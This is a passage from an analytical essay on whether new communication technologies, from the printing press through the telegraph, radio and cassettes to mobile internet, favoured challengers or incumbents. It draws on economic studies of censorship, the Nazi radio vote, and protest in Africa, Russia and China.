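The estimated fall was larger within 250 km of Paris than farther away, and larger inside France than outside it, though the differences between near and far cities were generally too small to be statistically reliable. Older accounts say that the trade moved from Paris to Lyon and other French towns, where the university's theologians could not enforce their rules, and that Dutch presses printed some of the banned works. The Paris list also had a larger effect in cities surrounded by places named after saints, which Becker and colleagues use as a rough sign of local piety. Some printers may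 have complied because they agreed with the Church.

Spain's 1551 list of banned books made almost no measurable difference, probably because the Inquisition had been prosecuting heretical authors and printers long before it appeared. In any five-year period, Spanish presses issued the work of at most one of the ten leading Protestant authors. Judging Spanish censorship by the effect of the list would therefore wrongly suggest that it had failed.

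The lists of Paris, Louvain and Venice reduced the printing of Protestant and other banned authors by similar amounts. From the Roman index of 1559 onward, however, Becker and colleagues find no effect on listed Protestants compared with unlisted ones. Presses around Rome had hardly printed these authors before 1559, so there was little to suppress there. This does not explain why the lists of Antwerp (1569) and Munich (1582) had no effect, because nearby cities still printed listed Protestants about as often as cities near Paris had before 1544. By then, many of the cities near Antwerp and Munich were beyond the Church's control.

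### Why Venice held out until 1559

Venice was the largest printing centre in Italy and produced almost half of the books published in Europe. Its first press opened in 1469, and printers worked with very little censorship until the 1540s. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, attribute this freedom to the republic's alliances. Venice could ignore the pope's demands because it was on good terms with England and with the Schmalkaldic League, the military alliance of Germany's Protestant princes.

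That protection disappeared in 1547, when Henry VIII of England died and Charles V defeated the League. Venice was also facing a growing Ottoman threat to its trade and needed the support of the pope and the emperor. That spring Venice set up a new court for heresy, which became the Venetian Inquisition.

Control still took twelve more years. The government never enforced a list of banned books drafted in 1549, which publishers opposed, and it withdrew another in 1554. It did obey a Roman order to burn the Talmud in 1553, which ended Hebrew printing in the city for at least a decade. In 1559 it gave in to papal pressure and enforced the Roman index. Ten years later a new law let the Inquisition inspect printers' shops and warehouses, and officials confiscated thousands of books between 1569 and 1571.

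Comino and colleagues followed 27 family firms that had been printing in Venice both before 1540 and after 1575. They counted 18 as exposed because, between 1520 and 1547, each had published at least one book that later appeared on an index of banned books. Until 1558, exposed and unexposed firms had similar trends in output. After 1559, the exposed firms published 6.6 fewer editions a year than they would have if the earlier gap between the two groups had continued, a fall of 49%.

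The 49% overstates the loss of printing in Venice as a whole. Comino and colleagues compared both groups with leading German and Swiss publishers and found that about half of the gap came from exposed firms printing less and half from unexposed firms printing more. Venice's three largest publishers in 1537–46 were all exposed firms, and the three largest in 1578–87 were all unexposed.

The effect went well beyond the banned titles. Books that later appeared on an index had made up only about 3.5% of the exposed firms' earlier output, and the decline was almost as large when banned books were excluded. This also addresses the concern that the data could undercount books that censors destroyed, since they cover only editions with at least one surviving copy. Publishers may have avoided other books because they could not predict what the next index would contain. The Roman index of 1564, for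 example, banned obscene books without defining obscenity. Firms with banned titles may also have lost customers and authors who feared the association. Comino and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, but vernacular literature declined more than religious books, which suggests that publishers were avoiding anything risky.

Becker and colleagues find that cities in the region printed listed authors much less often after Venice's list of 1549 appeared, even within the first ten years, although Comino and colleagues say nobody enforced it. One possible explanation is that other lists already banned some of these authors. The region studied also extended 500 km from Venice, well beyond the republic's borders. For Venice itself, 1559 is the better date for the first working control.

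Control in Venice weakened over time. When the pope issued a stricter index in 1596, Venetian printers objected, and Rome and Venice reached an agreement that largely favoured the printers. During the seventeenth century banned books began to circulate again, and Venetian presses eventually reprinted them.

### What control cost Italy

Censorship also reduced Italian scholars' output. Blasutto and de la Croix (2022), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, counted publications by members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750. The median published Italian scholar of 1470–1539 had 60 publications, counting later editions, compared with 50 across Europe. By 1680–1749 the medians were 20 in Italy and 44 across Europe.

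Banned authors were at first far more productive than others. The Church eventually banned work by 11% of scholars of 1470–1539, but by less than 5% of those of 1680–1749. Blasutto and de la Croix read this as a sign that talented people had moved to safer subjects.

To estimate how much of the decline censorship caused, they built a model in which each generation learns from the books the previous one left. Printers choose between books that fit Church teaching and books that challenge it, and the Church removes some of the challenging ones. In the model, removing 19% of the challenging books cut the share of authors writing them from 51% to 24% over about two centuries. Censorship lowered the average logarithm of publications per scholar by 34%, which is not the same as 34% fewer publications. About half of this effect came from authors moving to work that fit Church teaching.

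The 34% depends on the model's assumptions about how knowledge passes between generations, so the decline is better established than censorship's share of it. Italy's income per person also fell over the period, but in the model this explains much less of the decline. The losses fell mostly on scholars and readers and did not weaken the Church's hold on Italy, so they gave the popes little reason to stop censoring.

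### The Church's own use of printing

Catholics kept using the press after 1517. *Centers of Catholic and Protestant Printing (16th century)*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes writers on both sides attacking each other in print, with Protestants producing more, especially in everyday languages. But Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023) find in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* that religious printing in these languages rose sharply after 1517 in Catholic cities as well as Protestant ones.

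For printing, the date of the incumbent's first measured gain is almost useless as the end of the challengers' window. The Church was already selling printed indulgences in the 1450s, more than sixty years before Luther's theses, so the window would have ended before his challenge began. In the German Protestant cities, the Church never gained more from print than its challengers did. The date of the first working control on printing is therefore a better endpoint.

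### England, where control lapsed

Henry VIII published a list of banned books in 1529, a few years after smugglers began bringing in William Tyndale's English translation of the New Testament. In 1538 he required a licence for books in English and restricted imports of English books printed abroad. Kertcher and Margalit describe enforcement in these years as lax.

The English crown gained effective control of printing through the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers, which Queen Mary chartered in 1557. With few exceptions, only its members could print, and its officers could search premises and seize illegal books. Members wanted to stop rivals from copying their titles, so they had a commercial reason to do policing that the crown would otherwise have had to pay for. In 1586 the royal court of Star Chamber confined printing to London, apart from one press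 each at Oxford and Cambridge. These rules gave the crown a central point of control over printing, which did not exist in Germany.

Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641, during its quarrel with Charles I, and the licensing system collapsed. George Thomason, a London bookseller, collected about 22,000 pamphlets, newspapers and other items that appeared between 1640 and 1661. Parliament tried to restore licensing in 1643, and the Licensing Act of 1662 rebuilt much of the old system after the monarchy returned.

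In 1695 the House of Commons declined to renew the Licensing Act. Its members complained about the Stationers' Company's monopoly, searches of private houses and vague rules on offensive books, and hardly mentioned freedom of the press as a principle. Printers soon opened shops in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. Nobody had to get approval before printing any more, though ministers could still prosecute writers for seditious libel, and Parliament began taxing newspapers in 1712.

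The crown and its allies had held working control for well over a century, apart from the gap in the 1640s. The technology cannot explain why they lost it, since printers in 1695 used much the same wooden hand press as printers in 1557. The politics had changed, which fits Diamond's emphasis on political institutions. Capture can therefore be reversed, although nobody in 1600 had good grounds to predict when.

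### The Ottoman Empire, where printing came late

Jewish refugees from Spain set up a Hebrew press in Constantinople in the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. But no Muslim had official permission to print in Arabic script, which Ottoman Turkish used, until 1727, when the sultan allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, to print books on non-religious subjects. Later writers describe sultans banning printing in Arabic script in 1485 and 1515, but historians disagree about whether those decrees existed.

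*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) attributes the Ottoman delay in adopting printing to rulers' reliance on religious authorities. These authorities persuaded people that the rulers were legitimate, which made it cheaper to collect taxes and keep order. Much of their influence came from their role in passing on knowledge, which mass printing would have weakened. Guns posed no such threat, so the same rulers adopted artillery quickly. The paper argues that sultans accepted printing only once they had other sources of legitimacy.

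Low demand is a competing explanation, since Müteferrika's press issued only 17 titles before it stopped work in the 1740s and may have had few buyers even without restrictions. Both explanations can be true, because decades without cheap books would have kept the number of readers low. Either way, printing gave challengers who wrote in Ottoman Turkish no period of advantage in its first two and a half centuries. Schneier's expectation that outsiders get a head start does not hold here because a ruler could keep the technology from them before they had used it.

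### The dates for each place

The table leaves out the incumbent's first measured gain, since that date comes too early to be useful.

| Place | Presses available | First large use by challengers | First legal control | First working control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Protestant cities | 1450s–1470s | 1517–1520 | 1479 | None by Catholic authorities |
| Venice | 1469 | No clear date | 1547 | 1559 |
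| Spain | 1470s | None | 1502 | Before 1551 |
| England | 1476 | 1526 at the earliest | 1529 | 1557–1586, ended 1695 |
| Ottoman Empire (Arabic script) | 1727 | None before 1727 | 1485 or 1515, disputed | In effect until 1727 |

The German cities are the hardest to classify. Catholic authorities never regained control of the presses there, so one could treat the window as right-censored. One could instead end it in 1555, when the Peace of Augsburg gave Lutheran princes legal recognition and the right to set the religion of their territories. Lutherans in those territories then held power and were no longer challengers.

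In Venice, the window has a fairly clear closing date but no clear start. Smuggled copies of Luther's works circulated there soon after he wrote them, but they did not produce a mass movement that could mark the start.

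## Telegraph, radio and cassette tapes

Printing helped outsiders where rulers were slow to control it. Outsiders had no such chance with the telegraph in Britain and France, because both governments had legal power over it before any opposition movement could make much use of it.

### Telegraph wires, 1837 to 1870

Britain's first telegraph lines ran beside railway tracks. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1844* opened them to the public but gave the Crown first use. The *Electric Telegraph Company's Act 1846* set up the world's first public telegraph company and let the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for public order, take over its telegraphs during civil unrest for a week, or longer if necessary.

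He used the power within two years. The Chartists, a mass working-class movement demanding the vote for all men and a secret ballot, called a meeting on Kennington Common in south London for 10 April 1848, a few weeks after revolutions broke out across Europe. According to Grace's Guide's *Electric Telegraph Co*, the government used its powers that month to obstruct the Chartists' communications. The Kennington Chartist Project's *Kennington 1848* (2018) adds that the government sent its own orders by telegraph and brought troops into the capital by rail.

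The seizure probably took little away from the Chartists. Britain had 1,800 miles of telegraph by 1848, but the Chartists did not or could not use it, according to The Peel Web's *Railways, the telegraph and public order 1837-1848*. The government gained more from the telegraph. The historian F. C. Mather, quoted by The Peel Web, thought it helped ministers control local magistrates and make them respond to disorder more uniformly.

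According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP asked the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, on 28 July 1848 whether the government could stop people spreading false news by telegraph. Grey replied that he feared nobody could prevent such frauds. He could issue a warrant to take over all the company's equipment, so that no news went out without the government's approval. But the government would have to pay the company considerable compensation, so he would use the power only in extraordinary circumstances. Seizing the whole network suited an emergency like the one in April, but it was too drastic a response to everyday rumours.

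The *Telegraph Act 1868* let the Postmaster General buy the telegraph companies, and the Post Office ran Britain's inland telegraphs from 1870. According to *The Electric Telegraph Company is Nationalized*, the Post Office kept prices low so that as many people as possible could afford to send messages, and it never made a profit. Security therefore does not seem to have been the main motive.

The French state had a much longer head start. From 1794 it ran an optical telegraph, a chain of towers where operators moved large wooden arms into coded positions and read the next tower's signals through telescopes. By the 1840s the network covered almost 5,000 km and had more than 530 stations (Field 1994, *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*). Anybody could see the arms, but only the telegraph directors in the main cities had the codebook, and only senior officials could send messages.

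Until 1837 no French law stopped anyone but the state from building a telegraph. The historian Konrad Hauber recounts in *Komplott und Kommunikation* that a businessman, Alexandre Ferrier, tried to set up a private line between Paris and Rouen, and that from 1836 stock-market speculators tampered with the state's signals to send prices faster than the post. When the interior minister, Adrien de Gasparin, proposed a state monopoly in January 1837, he argued that recent uprisings had failed partly because the rebels had no long-distance communication of their own. The law passed with few votes against and took effect in May. Gasparin had an obvious reason to exaggerate the danger from rebels, since the known offenders were after money. But the law stopped opponents from building a telegraph before any of them had done so, which is the kind of preventive repression that Dragu and Lupu model.

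A law of November 1850 opened the state's new electric telegraph to the public from March 1851. Senders had to prove their identity, and officials could refuse messages that threatened public order or good morals. The monopoly on telecommunications that grew out of the 1837 law lasted into the 1990s.

Both governments could act early because the telegraph was easy to control. Few people could afford to build a continuous line over hundreds of kilometres or get permission to do so, and every message passed through a clerk. A few police officers in the central office could therefore stop all messages, whereas censors in Germany had faced printers in dozens of towns.

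Whoever controlled the telegraph stations could use the network, including a successful rebel. When Napoleon escaped from exile and marched on Paris in March 1815, the royal government ordered telegraph staff to keep working until they could no longer defend their stations, and then to destroy the stations. Napoleon took Paris on 20 March, and the telegraph administration promised him the same day that it would restore the broken lines. Two days later, officials in Lyon posted news of his arrival in Paris that they had received by telegraph.

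The telegraph was not necessarily cheap for outsiders to use, even when it was privately owned. In *Political Freedom Part 1*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Networks*, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler describes how American newspapers became large businesses. The founder of the *New York Herald* started it with $500 in 1835, but by 1850 starting a similar daily took about $100,000. Benkler attributes the increase to professional staff and faster presses, and adds that the telegraph made newspapers dependent on a few news agencies.

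### Radio licences and expensive transmitters

Radio needed no wires and at first seemed to need no central office. Many American boys and young men built sets and talked to strangers far away. Hargittai (1998), in *Reinventing Universal Broadcasting*, quotes the historian Susan Douglas as writing that radio in 1899 looked as if it might become a truly democratic, decentralised technology.

Two physical facts made radio easier to control than it looked. Transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so someone has to allocate frequencies and can refuse applicants. Police can also locate a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal from two places and finding where the lines cross. Illegal stations were therefore harder to hide than printers, who could work unnoticed in a cellar.

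Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 required every radio station to have a licence from the Postmaster General, long before anybody broadcast to the public. When broadcasting began, the BBC had a monopoly. Germany had reserved wireless telegraphy for the state by 1908. In 1923 and 1924 its postal service and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies, so no opposition party ever had a station.

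The United States introduced federal radio licences in 1912. The *Titanic* sank that April, and Hargittai writes that the press and public turned against amateurs partly because their signals had interfered with ships' messages. The navy took over the airwaves during the First World War. In 1919 the new Radio Corporation of America bought the American business of the British firm Marconi.

But American broadcasting was open for a few years. According to Benkler, the Department of Commerce issued its first five broadcasting licences in November 1921 and another 453 within eight months, many of them to universities, churches, unions and local shops. Transmitters cost more than receivers, but thousands of amateurs could afford small ones.

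The Department's rules then made broadcasting expensive. From January 1922 amateurs could not broadcast news, speeches or music. That summer the Department set aside a second frequency for stations with powerful transmitters of 500 to 1,000 watts, and barred those stations from playing records, so they had to pay for live performers. In 1925 it stopped issuing licences, and commercial companies began to buy out religious and educational stations. By 1926 the industry was well on the way to a few national networks paid for by advertising. The open period had lasted about five years, though it mostly benefited local institutions and hobbyists, not people trying to replace the government.

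### German radio and the Nazi vote

The best measurement of the political value of controlling radio comes from Germany. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) covers a period in which political control of the same stations changed hands.

From 1926 to 1928 a regulation kept politics off German radio. In 1929 nationalist parties, including the Nazis, forced a referendum against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. That year the government began broadcasting political news that favoured its own side, and the Nazis had almost no airtime for the next three years. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of radio. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March, Nazi officials appeared on air 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years. Hitler made 16 of the 28 appearances.

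Adena and colleagues compared the Nazi vote in about 950 districts with good and poor reception at the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to 1933. They calculated each district's signal strength from the location, frequency and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between, then used it to predict the share of households with a radio subscription. Their main equation was, in simplified form:

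Nazi vote share = β × slant × radio exposure + controls + district effect + election effect

Slant is 0 in 1928, when radio was neutral; −1 from 1929 to 1932, when it favoured the government; and +1 in 1933, when it favoured the Nazis. The district effect controls for lasting differences between districts, and the election effect controls for nationwide swings. A positive β means radio moved votes towards whichever side controlled it.

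β was positive. Their estimates for the two elections that followed a change of content are:

| | September 1930 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Side that radio favoured | Government | Nazis |
| Effect on the change in the Nazi vote of 8.2 points more predicted subscriptions | −1.8 points | +1.0 point |
| Actual Nazi vote | 18.2% | 43.9% |
| Estimated Nazi vote without radio | 22.3% | 41.0% |
| Share of listeners whom radio persuaded | 36.8% | 9.8% |

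The effects were larger when Adena and colleagues used actual subscriptions, with the predicted rate as an instrument. A typical difference in subscriptions between districts then had an effect of −2.9 points in 1930 and +2.0 points in 1933.

Transmitters stood near large cities, where people might have voted differently anyway. The researchers therefore adjusted for population, distance to a large city, religion, occupations, and how each district had voted in 1924, before most people had access to radio. Signal strength had no significant relationship with the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still neutral. To test whether the spread of new transmitters could explain the reversal, the researchers also fixed each district's signal at its level in a single year, and the effect still changed from negative to positive.

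The figures for an election without radio are less certain than the comparison between districts, because every district had some subscribers and the figures therefore extrapolate beyond the data. The persuasion figures also assume that four voters listened to each subscribed set. The lower figure for 1933 does not mean that the Nazis were worse broadcasters. They had only five weeks, aimed their campaign at poor workers who seldom owned a radio, and had to win votes for one party, which is harder than putting people off one.

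Radio had a modest effect compared with other forces. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% to 18.3% between 1928 and 1930, even though radio broadcasts opposed the party. Before the 1933 election, Hitler's government also arrested Communist leaders and suspended civil liberties. Radio added an estimated 2.9 points to the Nazi vote in that election, about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

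Radio hurt the Nazis while they were challengers and helped them once they were in power, so it did not inherently favour either outsiders or the authorities. Ministers had also made the takeover easier in the second half of 1932 by putting the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordering every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler's government inherited a centralised system that already broadcast for whoever governed, so it did not need time to learn to use radio.

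Radio then helped the Nazis recruit. It had made no significant difference to the number of new members in 1932, but Adena and colleagues estimate that it accounted for 58% of those who joined from February to May 1933. Later in the decade, a typical increase in signal strength raised the number of Jews deported from a city by 21%, mostly after denunciations by other Germans. But exposure reduced deportations where Jews had lived for centuries without a history of local persecution, so control of radio did not guarantee that listeners believed the message.

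### Father Coughlin's broadcasts

Outsiders could sometimes overcome the cost of radio, as the American priest Charles Coughlin did. He began broadcasting sermons from a Detroit station in 1926 and turned to politics during the Depression. The CBS network carried him nationally from 1930 but dropped him a year later, when he refused to tone down his attacks on financiers. He then bought airtime from individual stations, 33 of them by 1936, and listeners sent him thousands of letters a day, often with small donations. By the mid-1930s, about 30 million people were listening.

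Coughlin supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, but by 1936 he was accusing Roosevelt of serving bankers and communists, and he helped found the Union Party to run against him. The economist Tianyi Wang measured how the broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021).

Like Adena and colleagues, Wang calculated signal strength from transmitter records, but he isolated the effect of terrain. For each county he calculated the signal it received and the signal it would have received if the earth were smooth. Two counties might be equally far from equally powerful stations, with hills blocking the signal to only one. Those hills lay outside the counties and were unlikely to affect voting in any other way. The signal was unrelated to how counties had voted from 1920 to 1932.

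A typical increase in exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts cut Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 4%. Stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. The broadcasts persuaded about 28% of listeners to vote against Roosevelt, according to Wang in the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021). That rate is closer to the 37% for the German government's broadcasts in 1930 than to the 10% for the Nazis' in 1933, perhaps because Coughlin and the German government were both trying to turn voters against somebody.

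Coughlin gained little power from it. Most of the votes Roosevelt lost went to the Republicans, and the estimated gain for smaller parties was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The effect on opinion lasted longer, since counties with more exposure still gave Roosevelt about 3 points less in 1940 and 1944.

Private broadcasters ended Coughlin's access to radio. By the late 1930s he was openly antisemitic and sympathetic to fascism. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, adopted a code that kept controversial issues out of sponsored programmes. Hardly any station would sell him time after that, and he went off the air in 1940. The federal government did not act against his newspaper until 1942, when it banned the paper from the post.

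Because radio stations had many separate owners, Coughlin could still approach dozens of them after he lost CBS in 1931. That protection ended when the owners adopted a common code. The code was not wholly independent of the government, because stations depended on federal licences and so had a reason to avoid trouble with Washington. If radio's window for challengers opened with his first national broadcasts in 1930, it lasted ten years.

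### The same technology under different governments

Benkler points out that the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Britain and the United States all had radio and mass-circulation newspapers in the 1930s but used them very differently. The two dictatorships controlled what people could hear. Britain gave a broadcasting monopoly to a public broadcaster that had real editorial independence but served mainly an educated elite. The United States left broadcasting to companies funded by advertising.

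The comparison supports Diamond's emphasis on politics, but countries differ in many ways besides their governments. Germany provides a cleaner test. Between November 1932 and March 1933, its government and the direction of radio's influence changed, while its transmitters and listeners stayed almost the same.

Orwell's rule about cost also fits radio. Benkler describes a system of expensive centres and cheap receivers, in which a few could broadcast and everybody else could only listen. This was true in all four countries, whatever their politics. But in the United States the cost was partly a political choice, because small stations were affordable until the Department of Commerce reserved the best frequencies for high-power ones.

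Schneier's expectation that outsiders will take an early lead fits these cases worst. The French state had used its telegraph for more than thirty years before private rivals began to threaten its monopoly in the 1830s, so outsiders lagged behind the state. With the electric telegraph and European radio, outsiders needed permission to start.

### Cassette tapes in Iran

Governments had almost no central point at which to control cassette tapes. Philips introduced the compact cassette in 1963, and by the 1970s ordinary household machines could record as well as play. Anybody with two machines could copy a tape and pass it on. Tapes used no frequency that a ministry could withhold and gave off no signal that police could trace. Police could confiscate the tapes they found, but other copies kept circulating. Restricting blank tapes might have worked, but it would have deprived millions of people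 of music.

The shah of Iran controlled the older media through state radio and television and censorship of newspapers. In 1964 he expelled Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric who opposed him. Khomeini spent most of his exile in Najaf, an Iraqi shrine city that Iranian pilgrims visited. Pilgrims and supporters smuggled tapes of his sermons into Iran, where sympathisers copied them and distributed them through mosques and bazaars. From late 1977, as protests grew, the tapes reached a mass audience. After Khomeini moved to France in October 1978, supporters in Tehran recorded his statements over the telephone and copied those too. The shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, Khomeini returned on 1 February, and the monarchy fell ten days later.

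The tapes' contribution is hard to judge because they left no equivalent of the transmitter records that made the German and American studies possible. Khomeini's supporters also had the mosques, which gave them a distribution network and an audience that already trusted the clergy. Strikes had halted much of the oil industry, and the army declared itself neutral on the last day. Cheap copying alone was not enough to bring down a government. Soviet citizens had passed around home-made recordings of unofficial songs since the 1960s, and their government lasted until 1991.

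Within ten months, the new rulers took over the media that had choke points. Revolutionaries seized the state broadcaster on 11 February 1979, the day the monarchy fell. Khomeini banned music from radio and television in July, and in August the authorities closed several dozen newspapers and magazines. The constitution that voters approved in December reserved radio and television for the state. The government had much less success controlling cassettes. Exiled Iranian singers recorded pop music in Los Angeles, and smuggled copies sold widely in Iran despite the ban.

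### The dates for each case

| Case | Available to outsiders | First large use by challengers | First legal control | First working control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph, Britain | 1846 | None | 1844 | April 1848 |
| Telegraph, France | 1851 | None | 1837 | 1837 |
| Radio, Germany | 1923, as listeners only | None | 1908 | From the start |
| Radio, United States (Coughlin) | 1920 | 1930 | 1912 | 1940 |
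| Cassettes, Iran | Around 1970 | 1977–1978 | No clear date | None before February 1979 |

The first three cases have no window, but any average should still include them. Coughlin's ten years are the only complete window in the table, and he was one man with an unusual talent for radio.

In Iran, cassette tapes favoured the challengers for one to two years, until they won. The shah never found a way to stop the tapes, so this period is only a minimum estimate of how long the advantage could have lasted.

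## What the internet and mobile phones gave to challengers

Khomeini's cassettes carried one man's voice to many listeners, who could not answer him or hear what other listeners thought. Mobile phones and the internet let large audiences talk among themselves. In January 2001 Filipinos used text messages to gather crowds on an avenue in Manila after senators voted to keep evidence out of President Joseph Estrada's corruption trial, and he left office within a week. But crowds on the same avenue had helped to drive out Ferdinand Marcos in 1986, when almost nobody had a mobile phone. Finding out whether the new technology made a difference requires comparing places that had it with similar places that did not.

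### How cheap group communication helps protesters

People who want a new government will benefit if a protest succeeds, whether or not they took part, but only those who take part risk arrest. Many therefore stay at home, which economists call the collective action problem. Protesters are also safer in large crowds, because police can arrest fifty people but not fifty thousand.

Phones and social networks can reduce these difficulties. A video of police beating a detainee can reach a whole city in an evening, even if no newspaper will report it. The comments show viewers how many others are angry. As Little's model predicts, this can discourage them if they expected more anger. Organisers can then send out a time and place, and change the place if the police get there first.

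*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) divides the effects of social media on protest into two channels. The *information channel* increases the number of people who are dissatisfied with the government. The *collective action channel* makes people who are already dissatisfied more likely to turn out. Any free newspaper or radio station could supply the information, but only a medium that lets users talk to each other can do much to strengthen the collective action channel.

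### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology: Mobile Phones and Political Mobilization in Africa*, studied all of Africa from 1998 to 2012, when 2G networks, which carry calls and text messages, reached many places that had hardly any landlines. They combined detailed maps of signal coverage with the locations of protests reported in the news, and compared changes in protest across small areas of the same country.

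Phone companies tend to build in towns first, and towns also have more protests. To account for this, Manacorda and Tesei used lightning as an instrument for coverage, because lightning damages phone equipment and areas with more of it gained coverage more slowly. Lightning did not predict protest in the years before mobile phones arrived, which makes it less likely that stormy areas had fewer protests for other reasons.

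Mobile phone coverage increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. When a country's growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the protest data used. The effect was larger in cities, in non-democratic countries and where the state had captured the traditional media.

Journalists may hear about more protests in places with a phone signal, which would produce the same pattern in news reports. Manacorda and Tesei therefore also used the Afrobarometer, a survey in which Africans report whether they have taken part in protests, and found very similar results. The survey answers suggest that information and coordination each accounted for about half of the effect.

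Dragu and Lupu would infer that a government which allows a technology it could block expects to be safer with it than without it. Manacorda and Tesei suggest another reason for allowing phones: governments weigh the risk of unrest against economic and possible political gains. A government might accept somewhat more protest in a recession in return for faster growth in other years.

### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

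Russia held parliamentary elections in December 2011, and evidence of fraud set off protests that the government had not expected. On the first weekend after the elections, people demonstrated in 133 of the 625 cities that Enikolopov and colleagues studied. Most Russian social network users were on VK, a site similar to Facebook.

Cities where VK was popular might also have been more prone to protest, so the researchers looked for a chance reason that VK had spread more in some cities than in others. Pavel Durov launched it in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students there to apply for accounts. Their friends and relatives at home soon joined. A city that happened to send many students to the university in the same years as Durov therefore tended to have more VK users in 2011. The researchers used the number of those students as their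 instrument, and adjusted for how many students each city had sent several years earlier and later.

"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" estimates that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested, or how they had voted, before the network existed. The earlier protests were from 1987 to 1992, 1997 to 2002, and 2005.

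VK seems to have helped protesters more by letting them coordinate than by informing them. Cities with more VK users gave the ruling party and its presidential candidates a higher share of the vote, and a few weeks before the election, people there were less likely to say they would join a protest. Posts on VK were on average neutral or favourable to the government. But activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest, and VK's effect on protest was stronger in larger cities, where strangers have more trouble organising. Protests were also smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook, even though people on both networks were discussing the electoral fraud.

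In 2023 the researchers published an *Online Corrigendum* to the paper. They had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities, and so had miscalculated their distances from Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the correct distances, the number of students from Durov's years no longer predicted VK use. A standard measure of the instrument's strength fell from 11 to 0.7, and researchers usually want a value of at least 10.

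They think this happened because the two cities lie in the same direction from most of Russia, so the two distances were almost perfectly correlated and the calculation could not separate them. The instrument worked again when they used only one distance, or when they replaced both with driving distances, which they prefer because students probably travelled by road. With driving distances, 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by about 4 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 18%, close to the original results.

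The correction still weakens the evidence. In the corrected data, the two straight-line distances together predicted VK use well, so they may reflect a real influence on it, such as closer ties to Saint Petersburg. The preferred estimates are also imprecise: the chance of a protest could have risen by anywhere from 1.5 to 11 percentage points. A simple comparison of cities, without the instrument, gives an increase of only about half a point. It is reasonable to conclude that VK helped Russians protest, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

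Enikolopov and colleagues also doubt that the result would hold elsewhere, because a government that expects social networks to bring people onto the streets can prepare. The Russian government left the internet largely unregulated until 2012 and then began to restrict it. The protests did not change who ruled Russia, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency in March 2012.

### Mobile broadband and trust in government

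Mobile broadband, which began with 3G networks, made it practical to share photographs and videos from a phone. The world had four mobile broadband subscriptions per hundred people in 2007 and 75 in 2020. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) matched the spread of 3G to surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

*Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2021) reports that a decade of 3G expansion reduced people's approval of their government by the same amount as a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment would. The effect appeared only in countries that did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where the government controlled the traditional media. Life satisfaction did not fall, so 3G was not simply making people gloomier about everything.

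Part of the effect came from people learning about real corruption. Where corruption was actually high, people with 3G were more likely to think their government corrupt. In the least corrupt tenth of countries, 3G made people think better of their government, perhaps because they could see how much worse other governments were.

Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies from 2007 to 2018 and found that governing parties lost votes as 3G spread. Populist opposition parties on the left and right gained votes, but other opposition parties, including the Greens, did not. The researchers suggest that populist messages are simpler and suit short posts. They also compare these parties to the Nazis, who they say used radio to get around the established media, but the comparison is mistaken for the years before 1933, when radio reduced the Nazi vote.

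The study of Africa measured protest in general, the study of Russia measured one wave of protest, and the study of 3G measured trust. All three found that challengers gained, but under particular conditions: a recession, an unprepared government or an uncensored internet.

### Why the internet can prevent protests and also spread them

Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød reached a result less favourable to challengers in their book *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019). They counted internet addresses in 1,564 cities in 61 countries from 2005 to 2012 and found that protests were less likely to start in better-connected cities. Once a protest had started, however, the internet helped to keep it going and spread it to other cities.

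Sakor, Dahl and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Rise and Fall of the Twitter Revolution* how the internet can both help prevent protests and help them spread. Before a protest, online complaints show officials what people are angry about and who is organising them, so police can act early against a few individuals. Once thousands of people are protesting, arresting a few organisers achieves much less, and news of the protest reaches other cities before officials there are ready. Sakor and colleagues add that autocrats do not distribute internet access at random. Some of the difference between cities may therefore reflect where governments chose to build networks, and Weidmann and Rød had no equivalent of the lightning or the student numbers to help rule this out.

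Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found that social media helped protests and strikes spread between Chinese cities, despite censorship and even though users shared little explicit information about coordinating. The researchers measured how much information flowed between cities by tracking which posts people forwarded from 2009 to 2013, and compared this with records of thousands of protests and strikes between 2006 and 2017. Strikes spread mostly within the same industry and protests mostly among people with the same cause, according to a 2023 draft of the paper. Social media also increased the total number of protests and strikes.

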